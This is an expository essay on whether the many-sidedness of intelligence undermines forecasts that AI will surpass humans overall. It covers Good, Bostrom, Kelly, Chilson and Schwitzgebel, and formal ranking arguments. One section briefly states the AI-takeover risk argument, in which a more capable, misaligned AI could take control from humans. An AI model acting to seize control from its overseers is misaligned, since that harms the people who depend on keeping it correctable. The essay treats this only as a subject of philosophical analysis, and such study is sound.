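# Does the many-sidedness of intelligence undermine the claim that AI will surpass humans overall?

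## The claim that AI will surpass humans, and why many-sided intelligence seems to threaten it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already beat people at many mental tasks. Much writing on catastrophic risk from AI depends on the stronger claim that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans overall. Statisticians, philosophers, company heads and bloggers have made this claim for about sixty years, and for much of that time critics have answered that intelligence is many things rather than one.

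An ability is one kind of cognitive performance that can be better or worse independently of others. Mental arithmetic and finding the way back to a parked car are both abilities, and many people are good at the first and bad at the second. An ability profile is the list of levels that a person or a system reaches across many abilities. A school report is a small profile, which might show high marks in mathematics, average ones in history and poor ones in French. Parents who ask which of two children is "doing better at school" want a single answer, but comparing two such profiles only sometimes provides one.

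### The claim in its own words

The classic statement comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control (excerpt on Bookmate, a reading site).

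An AI that surpasses humans overall is now usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). A superintelligence would outperform people at nearly everything, including negotiating a lease and working out why the boiler has stopped, as a pocket calculator already does at long division.

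Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It means, roughly, AI that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks, much as a capable new office worker can do the accounts one month and deal with angry customers the next. Google DeepMind defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", a definition Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote. In *Three Observations*, the head of OpenAI, Altman (2025), calls AGI a "weakly defined term" and uses it for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. "Most cognitive tasks" and "many fields" are different bars, and neither definition specifies which tasks count. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed much the same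 view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test.

Forecasters have estimated when something close to Bostrom's idea might be achieved. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" to mean systems that are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026 they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that such systems will arrive before 2028.

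Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, Bostrom's covers virtually all domains, and the forecasters' covers virtually all tasks. Each compares a machine with people one activity at a time and requires the machine to do better in all or almost all of them. None of the definitions mentions an amount of intelligence. The idea that intelligence is a single quantity is part of the picture that usually accompanies them.

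### One line from mouse to machine

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who criticize this picture, call it the linear model of intelligence. On this model, one can rank all minds, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. The model doesn't imply anything about how fast intelligence grows. But talk about speed often presupposes the model, because a curve showing intelligence exploding over time needs a single measure of intelligence on its vertical axis.

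Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, drew the best-known version of this scale. *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, argues that in everyday life people picture a scale with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky's own diagram instead places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a long horizontal line, with the two humans almost together. He argues that both humans have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that their brains differ only by minor tweaks to one design, while a chimpanzee's brain is a different design. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter protested that Einstein belonged far off to the right. In Yudkowsky's account, they disagreed about the spacing, but neither questioned the use of a single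 line.

Nick Bostrom's book presents the same picture. In a quotation on organism.earth, he says that a dumb and a clever person have nearly indistinguishable minds "in a less parochial view". In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reproduce, he imagines a machine climbing past the human baseline, then the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, then a level vastly beyond that.

People who build AI systems talk this way too. Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, this means that multiplying the resources by ten always adds the same amount of intelligence, whether that takes a model from poor to passable or from excellent to better than anyone alive. In the essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2 December 2026), Brock replies that such talk makes sense only on a scale where equal steps are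 equal amounts, and that nobody has shown that intelligence has such a scale. Brock makes the same complaint about the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who ranked successive GPT models as a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler.

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, compared the narrow band of human intelligence to visible light in a post on 4 July 2025 that tried out several analogies for AGI. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, less than a doubling, while the whole electromagnetic spectrum runs from radio waves kilometres long to gamma rays shorter than an atom is wide. Someone with only eyes to go by would think the visible band was all the light there is. On this analogy, the range of human intelligence also looks wide from inside but is a sliver of what is possible. A week later, AGI Friday's *Does It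 Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* restated the argument. Reeves judged that AI in mid-2025 was still below the village idiot overall, once one counts agency (the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world). The alarming conclusion was that AI might still leap past the whole human range before anyone had understood what was happening.

The analogy illustrates how little the human range might matter as a machine passes through it, but it assumes the point in dispute, that minds can be ordered on a single scale. Wavelength puts every kind of light in order, and nobody has found a corresponding number for minds. Reeves grants this and describes the one-dimensional treatment as a simplification made for the analogy's sake.

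### How narrow is the band?

Even people who accept the line disagree about where humans sit on it. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) calls the argument for a fast crossing "superficially plausible". According to this argument, a series of imperceptible changes leads from the least intelligent human to the most intelligent, so the human band must be narrow, and AI will cross it too quickly to spend years as a mediocre employee.

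The record in games goes against that. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually for a long time before making a last, sudden jump. As late as September 2015, none had beaten a professional in a fair game, but six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

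Grace explains the mismatch by suggesting that differences between humans may come largely from harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but an engineer learns almost nothing from this about how hard the machine would be to improve. Small differences in brain design could then come with large differences in performance. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex tries out a more radical idea, a "Zoological IQ" scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans would then span most of the range between mouse and Einstein, and an AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee might need fifty more to pass Einstein.

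Alexander offers these numbers as a guess, and it is hard to see what could confirm them. Yudkowsky measures distance by brain design and Grace by games won, and neither method measures intelligence in general. The width of the human band has no definite value until someone specifies what the scale measures.

A third explanation in the same post abandons the idea of a line. Machines may only seem to linger at a human level because they are far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, and the average happens to fall in the human range. Alexander gives the example of the self-driving car of 2017, which had split-second reflexes and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or with an animal running into the road. He still found it odd that the average should fall in the human range so often. One commenter replied that people only stage contests between humans and computers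 when both have a realistic chance of winning, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

Such unevenness is usually called jaggedness. A jagged system is superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, measured against the human profile of abilities. A self-driving car that never gets lost but can't handle ice is one example.

### The risk argument in its simple form

The case for worrying about all this needs surprisingly little of the picture. In its simple form it goes as follows.

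1. The capability of AI systems keeps rising.
2. At some point it will pass the human level overall.
3. An AI that is more capable than humans, and whose goals conflict with theirs, could take control from them.
4. So there is a risk of catastrophe.

People usually support premise 1 with the trends that Altman and the forecasters describe, and premise 3 with the history of our own species. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) observes that humans owe their dominant position on Earth to their brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. If intelligence put humans in charge, a more intelligent system might displace them. AI researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The conclusion is stated as a risk because premise 3 applies only to misaligned systems, and not to an AI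 that surpassed humans in every respect but shared their goals.

The argument has no premise about how fast AI crosses the human range or how wide that range is. Even if the crossing takes decades, as Grace's figure of fifty years for chess suggests it might, premise 2 can still be true. Reeves came round to this view in the second post, writing that it mostly does not matter whether AI leaps over the human range or walks through it.

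The objection from many-sidedness targets premise 2. It also affects premise 3, because "more capable than humans" there depends on what "the human level overall" means in premise 2. The philosopher David Chalmers was unusually open about the argument's dependence on an overall comparison. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three grades of machine: AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He notes that these definitions take for granted that intelligence is a real property and that one system can have more of it than another. Without that assumption, the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not make sense. He provisionally assumes that some measure assigns a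 value to every system, and promises to return to what happens without one.

### The objection, and what it leaves to settle

The objection rejects Chalmers's assumption, arguing that intelligence is a collection of many abilities that need not rise together, so there is no single amount of it in which a machine could overtake people. On this view, "smarter than humans" either has no clear meaning or will never be true of machines, because they will remain better at some things and worse at others.

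Reeves replies that AGI is simply the point where no blatant deficiencies remain, however many abilities there are. This leaves open whether the danger depends on AI reaching that point, or on anyone being able to say when it does.

Nobody in this dispute denies that intelligence involves many abilities. Irving John Good observed in the founding paper, as quoted on organism.earth, that machines lead in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people in imagination. Altman describes intelligence as a logarithm, and in the same essay he predicts that AI software engineers will be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others". Both still forecast that AI will surpass humans, so an objector has to show that many-sidedness undermines the forecast. It might do so in three places.

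One problem is what "smarter overall" means. If the machine is ahead on some abilities and the human on others, there may be no fact about which is smarter overall, just as there may be no fact about which of two very different school reports is better.

The many-sidedness of intelligence could also make the claim false, even if its meaning is clear. Good's definition clearly requires a machine to outperform every human at every intellectual activity, so the claim would never come true if AI had even one weakness it couldn't overcome.

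The last is whether the danger depends on either. Someone might think that "smarter overall" is hopelessly vague, or that AI will always have some embarrassing gap, and still think that a machine could take control from humans. A commenter on Reeves's second post holds nearly that view. They expect even very skilled AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb, and they expect the existential risk to remain, but in a weirder form than people usually imagine.

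## The objection, premise by premise

People who object to the forecast that AI will surpass humans agree that intelligence consists of many abilities, but they draw different conclusions. Some conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Others think any overall score is arbitrary, because someone else could build an equally good score that reverses the ranking. Still others find the phrase clear enough but predict that no AI system will ever fit it, because people will always be better at something. A reply to one of these objections may not answer the others, and writers often switch between them.

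### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, gave the objection its best-known form in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay of 2017. Audiences at his talks kept asking whether superhuman AI would take everyone's jobs and resources and drive humanity extinct. Kelly lists five assumptions behind the fear and counters each with what he calls a heresy. The first heresy is that intelligence has more than one dimension, which makes "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". In steps, the argument runs like this:

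1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and a mind can be strong in one and weak in another.
2. So there is no single scale of intelligence.
3. One mind can be smarter than another only if both have a place on such a scale.
4. So "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

Kelly never states step 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

His evidence mostly supports the first two steps. He writes that people who draw intelligence as a line treat it like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. He compares this to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish near the bottom and humans at the top. A better chart of evolution is a disk that grows outward from the earliest organisms, with every living species on the rim. Cockroaches and people have equally long records of successful reproduction, so neither ranks above the other.

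Kelly then names eight animals, among them a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale, and asks how anyone would rank them by intelligence. Nobody has evidence for a correct order. He rejects the idea that animal minds hardly differ, because zoologists have found remarkable differences in how animals think. The animals might all have the same amount of general intelligence, but researchers have no single measure of it, only separate measures for many kinds of cognition. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is less intelligent than people in other ways. Machines' abilities are uneven too. A calculator excels at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and a search engine can store every word on six billion web pages.

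Kelly's animal examples make a good case against a complete ranking of minds, but he chose animals that are hard to rank. Few people would hesitate to call a gorilla smarter than a clam. Some pairs of minds may be impossible to rank even though others are easy, and the forecast about AI concerns only one pair, people and some future machine. Kelly also observes that nobody has a measure that could settle whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and he expects the same problem with smartness. That would make comparisons difficult, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that they are meaningless.

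The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Felten points out that the first heresy contains two claims. One is that intelligence has many dimensions, and he leaves that open, for people and for machines. The other is that if it does, "smarter than humans" means nothing, and he rejects that outright, because one entity can be ahead of another in every dimension. The usual name for this relation is dominance: one ability profile dominates another when it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. A pupil with better marks in every subject is doing better at school, however many subjects there are. (By Kelly's reasoning, as a parody from 2017 pointed out, no machine could be larger than a human, since size has several dimensions too.)

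Felten adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true. It would only have to outperform people, not resemble a human mind or grow without limit.

A commenter on the Princeton CITP post raised the fair objection that we can't say one mind is ahead on every component of intelligence without a list of the components, and there is no agreed list. Kelly's argument doesn't depend on this problem, but the next argument does.

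### Too many scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that anyone can build an overall score, and that these scores will conflict.

They start from a definition. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Even a very simple system succeeds at some goal somewhere, and no finite system succeeds at every goal everywhere, so generality comes in degrees. The argument then goes as follows:

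1. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and minds differ in which of them they can handle.
2. An overall score requires a list of these goals and environments, and a weight for each item on the list.
3. No list and no set of weights is the right one.
4. For any plausible score, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.
5. So there is no non-arbitrary answer to which of two minds is smarter overall, or by how much.

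They describe how a determined scorer would divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, test the system on all of them and combine the results into one number. The formula might even include a penalty, so that gross incompetence at something important lowers the total despite a brilliant result elsewhere. The system may then score 3.56 on this scoring model, Model X, but there will always be another scoring model, Model Y.

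Who scores higher overall can depend on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose a machine scores 90 at written reasoning and 30 at handling physical objects, and a person scores 60 at both. With equal weights, they tie at 60. If reasoning counts for two thirds, the machine wins by 70 to 60, and if it counts for one third, the machine loses by 50 to 60. The list of abilities matters as much as the weights. If the scorer splits "handling objects" into grasping, pouring and folding, gives the machine 30 and the person 60 at each, and weights all four abilities equally, the machine's total falls to 45 and the person's stays at 60, although neither has changed.

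A natural solution is to use the tasks that people care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this list has shifted over time. Mastery of chess used to count as a peak of human intellect but lost that status once machines achieved it. They also think the choice of human tasks is hard to defend in principle. People function in a tiny range of environments, and almost all human plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. People can't sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. Faulting a language model for failing in a desert without a power source would be as unfair as faulting a human for swimming badly by a dolphin's standards.

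This is a good reason not to treat the human list as a measure of intelligence in general, but it has less force against a forecast about danger. If the worry is that AI could take control from humans, the abilities used in laboratories, markets, armies and computer networks matter a great deal, and echolocation hardly matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Having a particular worry already narrows the list, though it leaves open how much weight each remaining ability should get.

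Another way out would be to discover one real capacity behind success at all these tasks. The best-known candidate is the general factor, a statistical summary of how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. They see no reason to think that picking out objects in a cluttered room, which takes very complex processing, draws on the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. But a definition of intelligence that excludes vision would omit a large part of most people's thinking. IQ tests don't help much with machines, because at best they track some broader capacity in humans. Language models already score above the human average on them, which doesn't by itself show that human-level AGI has arrived.

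Their case here depends partly on how strongly different abilities are correlated. They write that a single score throws away a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". If the correlations were strong, most reasonable scores would usually agree, and the choice between Model X and Model Y would matter much less.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also make a concession that limits their argument. They say chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". No single metric of narrowness is the right one, but the comparison is still sound because nearly all the plausible metrics agree. The same could hold for intelligence. In a passage they quote against him, Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the best AI was far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". This can be true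 without one correct metric, provided the reasonable ones agree, as they did about the AI systems of 2014.

### A mixture that never ends

The remaining objection is a prediction that AI will beat people at more and more things, but that no single system will ever beat them at everything.

1. AI systems work differently from human minds, so their strengths and weaknesses fall in different places.
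2. However good an AI system becomes, it will therefore be worse than people at something.
3. An AI system is smarter than humans overall only if it is better at everything.
4. So no AI system will ever be smarter than humans overall.

Kelly makes this prediction too, in the same essay on The Technium. He writes that future AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". This contradicts his first heresy, that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because his prediction implies that the phrase could mean doing everything better than people do.

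Kelly's evidence for the prediction comes from the industrial revolution. After two hundred years, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does physically. He also argues that engineering trade-offs prevent a generalist from beating specialists.

The comparison with industrial machines is weaker than it looks. Factory owners had little reason to pay for one machine that could do everything a body can, whereas several AI companies have made generality their stated goal. Software is also much easier to combine than cranes and lathes are. A program that can use a calculator, a chess engine and a search engine has the strengths of all three, and whether it counts as one entity depends largely on how we choose to count. Kelly himself expects engineers to combine different kinds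 of thinking into complex "societies of mind". Industrial machines also put hand-loom weavers out of work, even though no single machine could do everything a body can.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a better reason for expecting a lasting mixture of strengths and weaknesses. They call human-like thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance in some areas with failures that few humans would make. Even an animal as strange to us as an octopus has to find food and a mate, as we do. AI lacks that shared background. It runs on different hardware and learns differently, and its makers choose its goals.

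Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, and a program that had classified it correctly will then get it wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. The programs used a different method from people and made different mistakes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They infer that a bizarre error on one task, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, does not show that a system is unintelligent overall. A high score on one test also does not show that it is broadly capable.

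They conclude from the difference in design that people will "likely continue to have some patterns of strength" that machines don't match. The examples make it plausible that AI will keep making odd mistakes, but they don't establish that people will stay ahead at any particular ability. Computers do arithmetic very differently from a person with pencil and paper, yet there is no part of arithmetic at which people are still quicker or more reliable. A different design suggests a different profile of abilities, but it doesn't determine how good AI will be at its weakest ability.

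In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), Susan Schneider, the philosopher whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, contrasts AGI with what she calls savant systems. These are jagged systems, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots. On what she calls the strict definition, AGI is indistinguishable from a normal human at ordinary cognitive tasks. Current chatbots could never meet that definition just by improving, because developers would also have to "dumb down" the skills at which chatbots already surpass people.

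Schneider warns that people who wait for human-like AI as a sign that superintelligence is near might never see one. She also uses "hyperintelligent AI" for any system that is either a savant or a superintelligence, so her categories allow for a system with no significant gaps. She describes a mixture of strengths and gaps, but the claim that it will last comes from Kelly and, more cautiously, from Chilson and Schwitzgebel. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, points out that the first machine to close those gaps and match people at every mental skill would in practice be much better than them at many, so it might look "very super-human" rather than human-level.

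### Did anyone claim there was a single scale?

Critics usually attribute belief in a single scale of intelligence to Bostrom. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Davis accuses him of treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value. The philosopher Vincent Müller made a similar remark in 2020 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He wrote that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "seem to assume" that intelligent agents are totally ordered in the mathematical sense, which means that any two can be compared, as any two numbers can. Kelly's parrot and octopus are a counterexample if neither is smarter than the other and they are not equal. The remark no longer appears in the superintelligence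 section of the entry's 2026 revision.

Bostrom's wording is mixed on whether intelligence is a single scale. His first chapter describes general intelligence in terms of several things, including common sense and the ability to learn, reason and plan "across a wide range of natural and abstract domains". A few lines later, he compares progress in AI to a train that will probably rush straight through "Humanville Station", which suggests a single scale. His third chapter distinguishes superintelligences that are fast, that consist of many smaller minds working together, or that think in ways people can't. According to a summary in *Superintelligence 5*, these are good at different kinds of task, which fits poorly with a single scale.

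The most explicit passages appear in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom calls one-dimensionality a simplifying assumption and writes that one could instead represent "a cognitive ability profile as a hypersurface in a multidimensional space". The equations for the growth of intelligence that Davis complained about are "intended for illustration only". Bostrom also anticipates the point about IQ tests, writing that if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could actually do, and it might be a bundle of tricks for solving test questions.

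So Bostrom did not hold the view that Davis attributes to him. But Davis had expected that defence. He wrote that Bostrom would surely call the single dimension a simplification, and that the argument still "depends rather strongly on this idealization", above all where Bostrom expects a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence. Pointing to Bostrom's disclaimer doesn't answer this objection, so his defenders need a version of the argument that works without the single dimension.

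MIRI borrows an argument from Chalmers that doesn't require an overall measure of intelligence. Suppose people can create systems that are better at programming than people are, and those systems can create still better programmers. Suppose also that programming ability goes along with various specific reasoning abilities. Then one should expect all of those abilities to grow explosively, unless something prevents it. The argument doesn't use the word "intelligence", and MIRI finds it more plausible than Bostrom's own version.

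*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) takes Davis's worry further. It finds three notions of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. Runaway growth makes sense for a single quantity, because a quantity can grow in proportion to its own size. Superhuman skill at hacking, science and persuasion, however, requires the full range of human abilities. Bostrom's argument needs both runaway growth and this range of abilities, and according to the critique no single notion provides both. One reader replied that an AI could improve itself "on several variables at once". Chalmers's version of the argument also relies on this assumption, which could turn out to be false. MIRI lists as an open question whether the other important abilities would rise along with programming or "lag far behind".

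MIRI also defends the use of vague quantities in general. It imagines a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago who notices that writing preserves good ideas and that good ideas lead to better ones. He predicts that if writing spreads, society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. Knowledge has no natural unit, and historians could measure it with many different indexes, but the merchant would have been roughly right. This is a fair answer to the worry about arbitrary scores when the changes are very large, as they were with writing, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular AI system has just overtaken people.

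More recent defenders of the risk argument grant the premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an online supplement with a page titled *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* (a scalar can be expressed as a single number). The page cites Davis as a source of the objection and answers "No" to the question in its title. It also grants that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that progress can run into bottlenecks, but it denies that any of this will stop AI near the human level. It argues that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and humans still "blow chimpanzees out of the water".

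The example shows that a very large gap can open up between two many-sided minds. The supplement says only that such a gap could open up between AI and people, and the example doesn't show that it will.

### What each objection would have to establish

To make the forecast meaningless, Kelly would have to rule out even comparing people with a machine that is better at every ability. He could do that only by denying that minds can be compared one ability at a time. But his own evidence consists of such comparisons, including one in which squirrels are better than people at remembering acorns.

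Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument would defeat the forecast if reasonable scores continued to rank AI and humans differently however far AI advanced. For every Model X, there would have to be a Model Y that puts people ahead and is a sensible way to score minds for the purpose at hand. The more abilities AI overtakes people in, the fewer such models there are. If AI came to match or exceed people in every ability, and exceed them in at least one, there would be none, because every score that gives each ability some positive weight would rank AI higher.

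The prediction that AI will always be better than people at some things and worse at others requires at least one ability at which people will always be better, and a reason why AI can't catch up beyond its being built differently. How much such a gap would refute depends on the forecast. One permanent gap of any size would rule out Good's ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom requires superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest", and a machine could meet that standard while remaining very bad at a few things.

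## When one mind can be called smarter overall than another

Kelly assumes that one mind can be smarter than another only if both can be ranked on a single scale. But people often compare things without one. Most people would agree that a country with fair elections, free newspapers and independent courts is more democratic than a country with none of them, even though democracy has no unit of measurement. Whether other comparisons can be made this way depends on the kind of ordering they need.

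### Orders, dominance and weights

A total order, which Müller thought Bostrom assumed, is complete (it ranks every pair) and transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C). Mathematicians call it a "weak order" if different things can tie, as two people of the same height do. A partial order is also transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. Ancestry, for example, ranks your grandmother above both you and your cousin, but it doesn't rank the two of you, since neither is the other's ancestor.

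Kelly's examples of the octopus and the parrot count against a total order, in which any two minds can be ranked, but not against a partial order, which may leave some pairs unranked. Dominance gives a partial order, because it doesn't rank two minds when each is better than the other at something.

A weighted score multiplies a mind's level in each ability by that ability's weight and adds up the results. It ranks any two minds, but someone has to choose the weights.

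Suppose a person scores 50 on each of four abilities: arithmetic, recalling facts, writing and reading a visual scene. An AI system scores 90, 80, 70 and 30, so neither is better at everything. If the first three abilities get equal weight, the AI averages 80 on them, 30 points more than the person, and it trails by 20 points at reading a scene. If w is the share of the total weight on scene-reading, the AI has the higher overall score when 30 × (1 − w) is greater than 20 × w, or when w is below 60 percent. The AI therefore still comes out ahead if scene-reading counts for half of intelligence.

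Dividing the remaining weight unequally doesn't change the figure much. It falls to 50 percent if all of that weight goes to writing, where the AI's lead is smallest, and rises to 67 percent if it all goes to arithmetic.

If the AI now improves only at reading scenes, the person's case gets weaker. When the AI reaches 49, the person leads only if scene-reading carries more than about 97 percent of the weight. At 51 the AI dominates, so no choice of weights can put the person ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel may still be right that every set of weights is arbitrary, but the choice no longer affects who is ahead.

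### Stretching a scale

The figure of 97 percent depends on how the tester numbered the scales. If the tester marks scene-reading out of 1,000 instead of 100 and leaves the other three scales alone, a one-point gap in scene-reading becomes a ten-point gap, and 97 percent becomes 75, even though neither side's abilities have changed. The change is larger with the AI's original profile. When all four abilities count equally, the AI wins by 67.5 to 50 on the original scales but loses by 135 to 162.5 after the change.

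| AI's original score at scene-reading (person: 50) | Weight above which the person leads | The same, with that scale stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 13% |
| 40 | 75% | 23% |
| 49 | 97% | 75% |
| 51 | none | none |

Only the last row stays the same, because 510 is more than 500 just as 51 is more than 50. Stretching a scale has the same effect as giving the ability it measures more weight, so "60 percent of the weight" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the units.

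How far a scale can legitimately be stretched depends on what its numbers represent. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, distinguish three common kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so any renumbering that preserves the order is as good as the original. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also makes the relative sizes of gaps meaningful, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as mass, has a real zero, so only its unit is arbitrary. The abilities in a profile may well be measured on different kinds of scale. The number of digits someone can remember seems to form a ratio scale, while judges of short stories may only be able to rank them.

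If every ability had a ratio scale, the scorer could get around the tenfold stretch by multiplying the levels together, with the weights as exponents, instead of adding them. A change of unit would then multiply both sides' scores by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Under this rule, the AI with 90, 80, 70 and 30 still beats the person when all four abilities count equally, and it stays ahead until scene-reading carries about 48 percent of the weight. But the scorer still has to choose the weights, and few tests of ability have a zero that means "none at all", which a ratio scale requires.

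### Vague, but not meaningless

A mathematical result seems to support Kelly. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into one overall ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply the proof to words like "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent" by treating each underlying dimension as a voter. The method must produce a complete and transitive ranking for every possible set of profiles. It must rank one thing above another overall if it is ahead on every dimension, and its ranking of two things must not depend on a third. No single dimension may always decide the result. If there are at least three things to rank, and the scores reveal only which is ahead of which on each dimension, no method can meet all these conditions. "Smarter overall" would then be incoherent, though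 "smarter at arithmetic" would still make sense.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden find that hard to believe, since people use such words successfully every day, so they look for a condition to give up. Without completeness, one can rank by dominance alone, but then most pairs go unranked. They prefer to say that the scores often contain more information than order alone, which makes weighted sums possible. They also mention that a method might not need to cover very unrealistic profiles, such as a person with superb verbal ability and terrible spatial reasoning. That may be reasonable for people, but it doesn't help with machines, whose profiles can be that lopsided.

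Hedden and Nebel also consider a harder case, in which different respects have different kinds of scale. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that, under conditions much like Arrow's, one group of respects would then have to decide every comparison and the rest would have no effect. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits comparison. They argue that overall comparisons are possible, but they don't offer a method for making them and doubt that one method would suit every concept.

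D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that the comparison is vague if many weightings are acceptable and none is correct. They compare Bill, who has strong muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, with a series of possible Suzys. Every Suzy has somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill, but each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but nobody can say where in the series the change comes. Some cases are still clear, because on their account "x is healthier than y" is definitely true when it holds on every acceptable way of combining the aspects of health, and definitely false when it holds on none.

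The same test works for "smarter overall", and it is easier to pass than a test of dominance because an AI can have a real weakness and still be ahead of people on every reasonable weighting. In the four-ability example, the AI passes if every reasonable scorer gives scene-reading less than half the weight on the original scale. The test depends on agreement about which scales and weightings are reasonable, so people who disagree about that may also disagree about whether the AI has passed.

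### Larger than a person

The best-known reply to the meaninglessness objection is an April Fools' joke. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) presents seven mock proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human, each adapting a familiar kind of argument against superhuman AI by replacing intelligence with size. According to one, "human-level largeness" could mean a person's height, volume or weight, or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and since there are infinitely many such measures, any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. Garfinkel and colleagues admit in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". Reeves, in AGI Friday, calls the paper his favourite answer to people who say that intelligence isn't linear.

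The joke works because everyone knows that a lorry is larger than a person. It is taller, bulkier and heavier, so nobody has to choose between those measures before calling it larger. A lamp post or a weather balloon is larger than a person by some measures and smaller by others, so there is no clear answer to whether it is larger overall.

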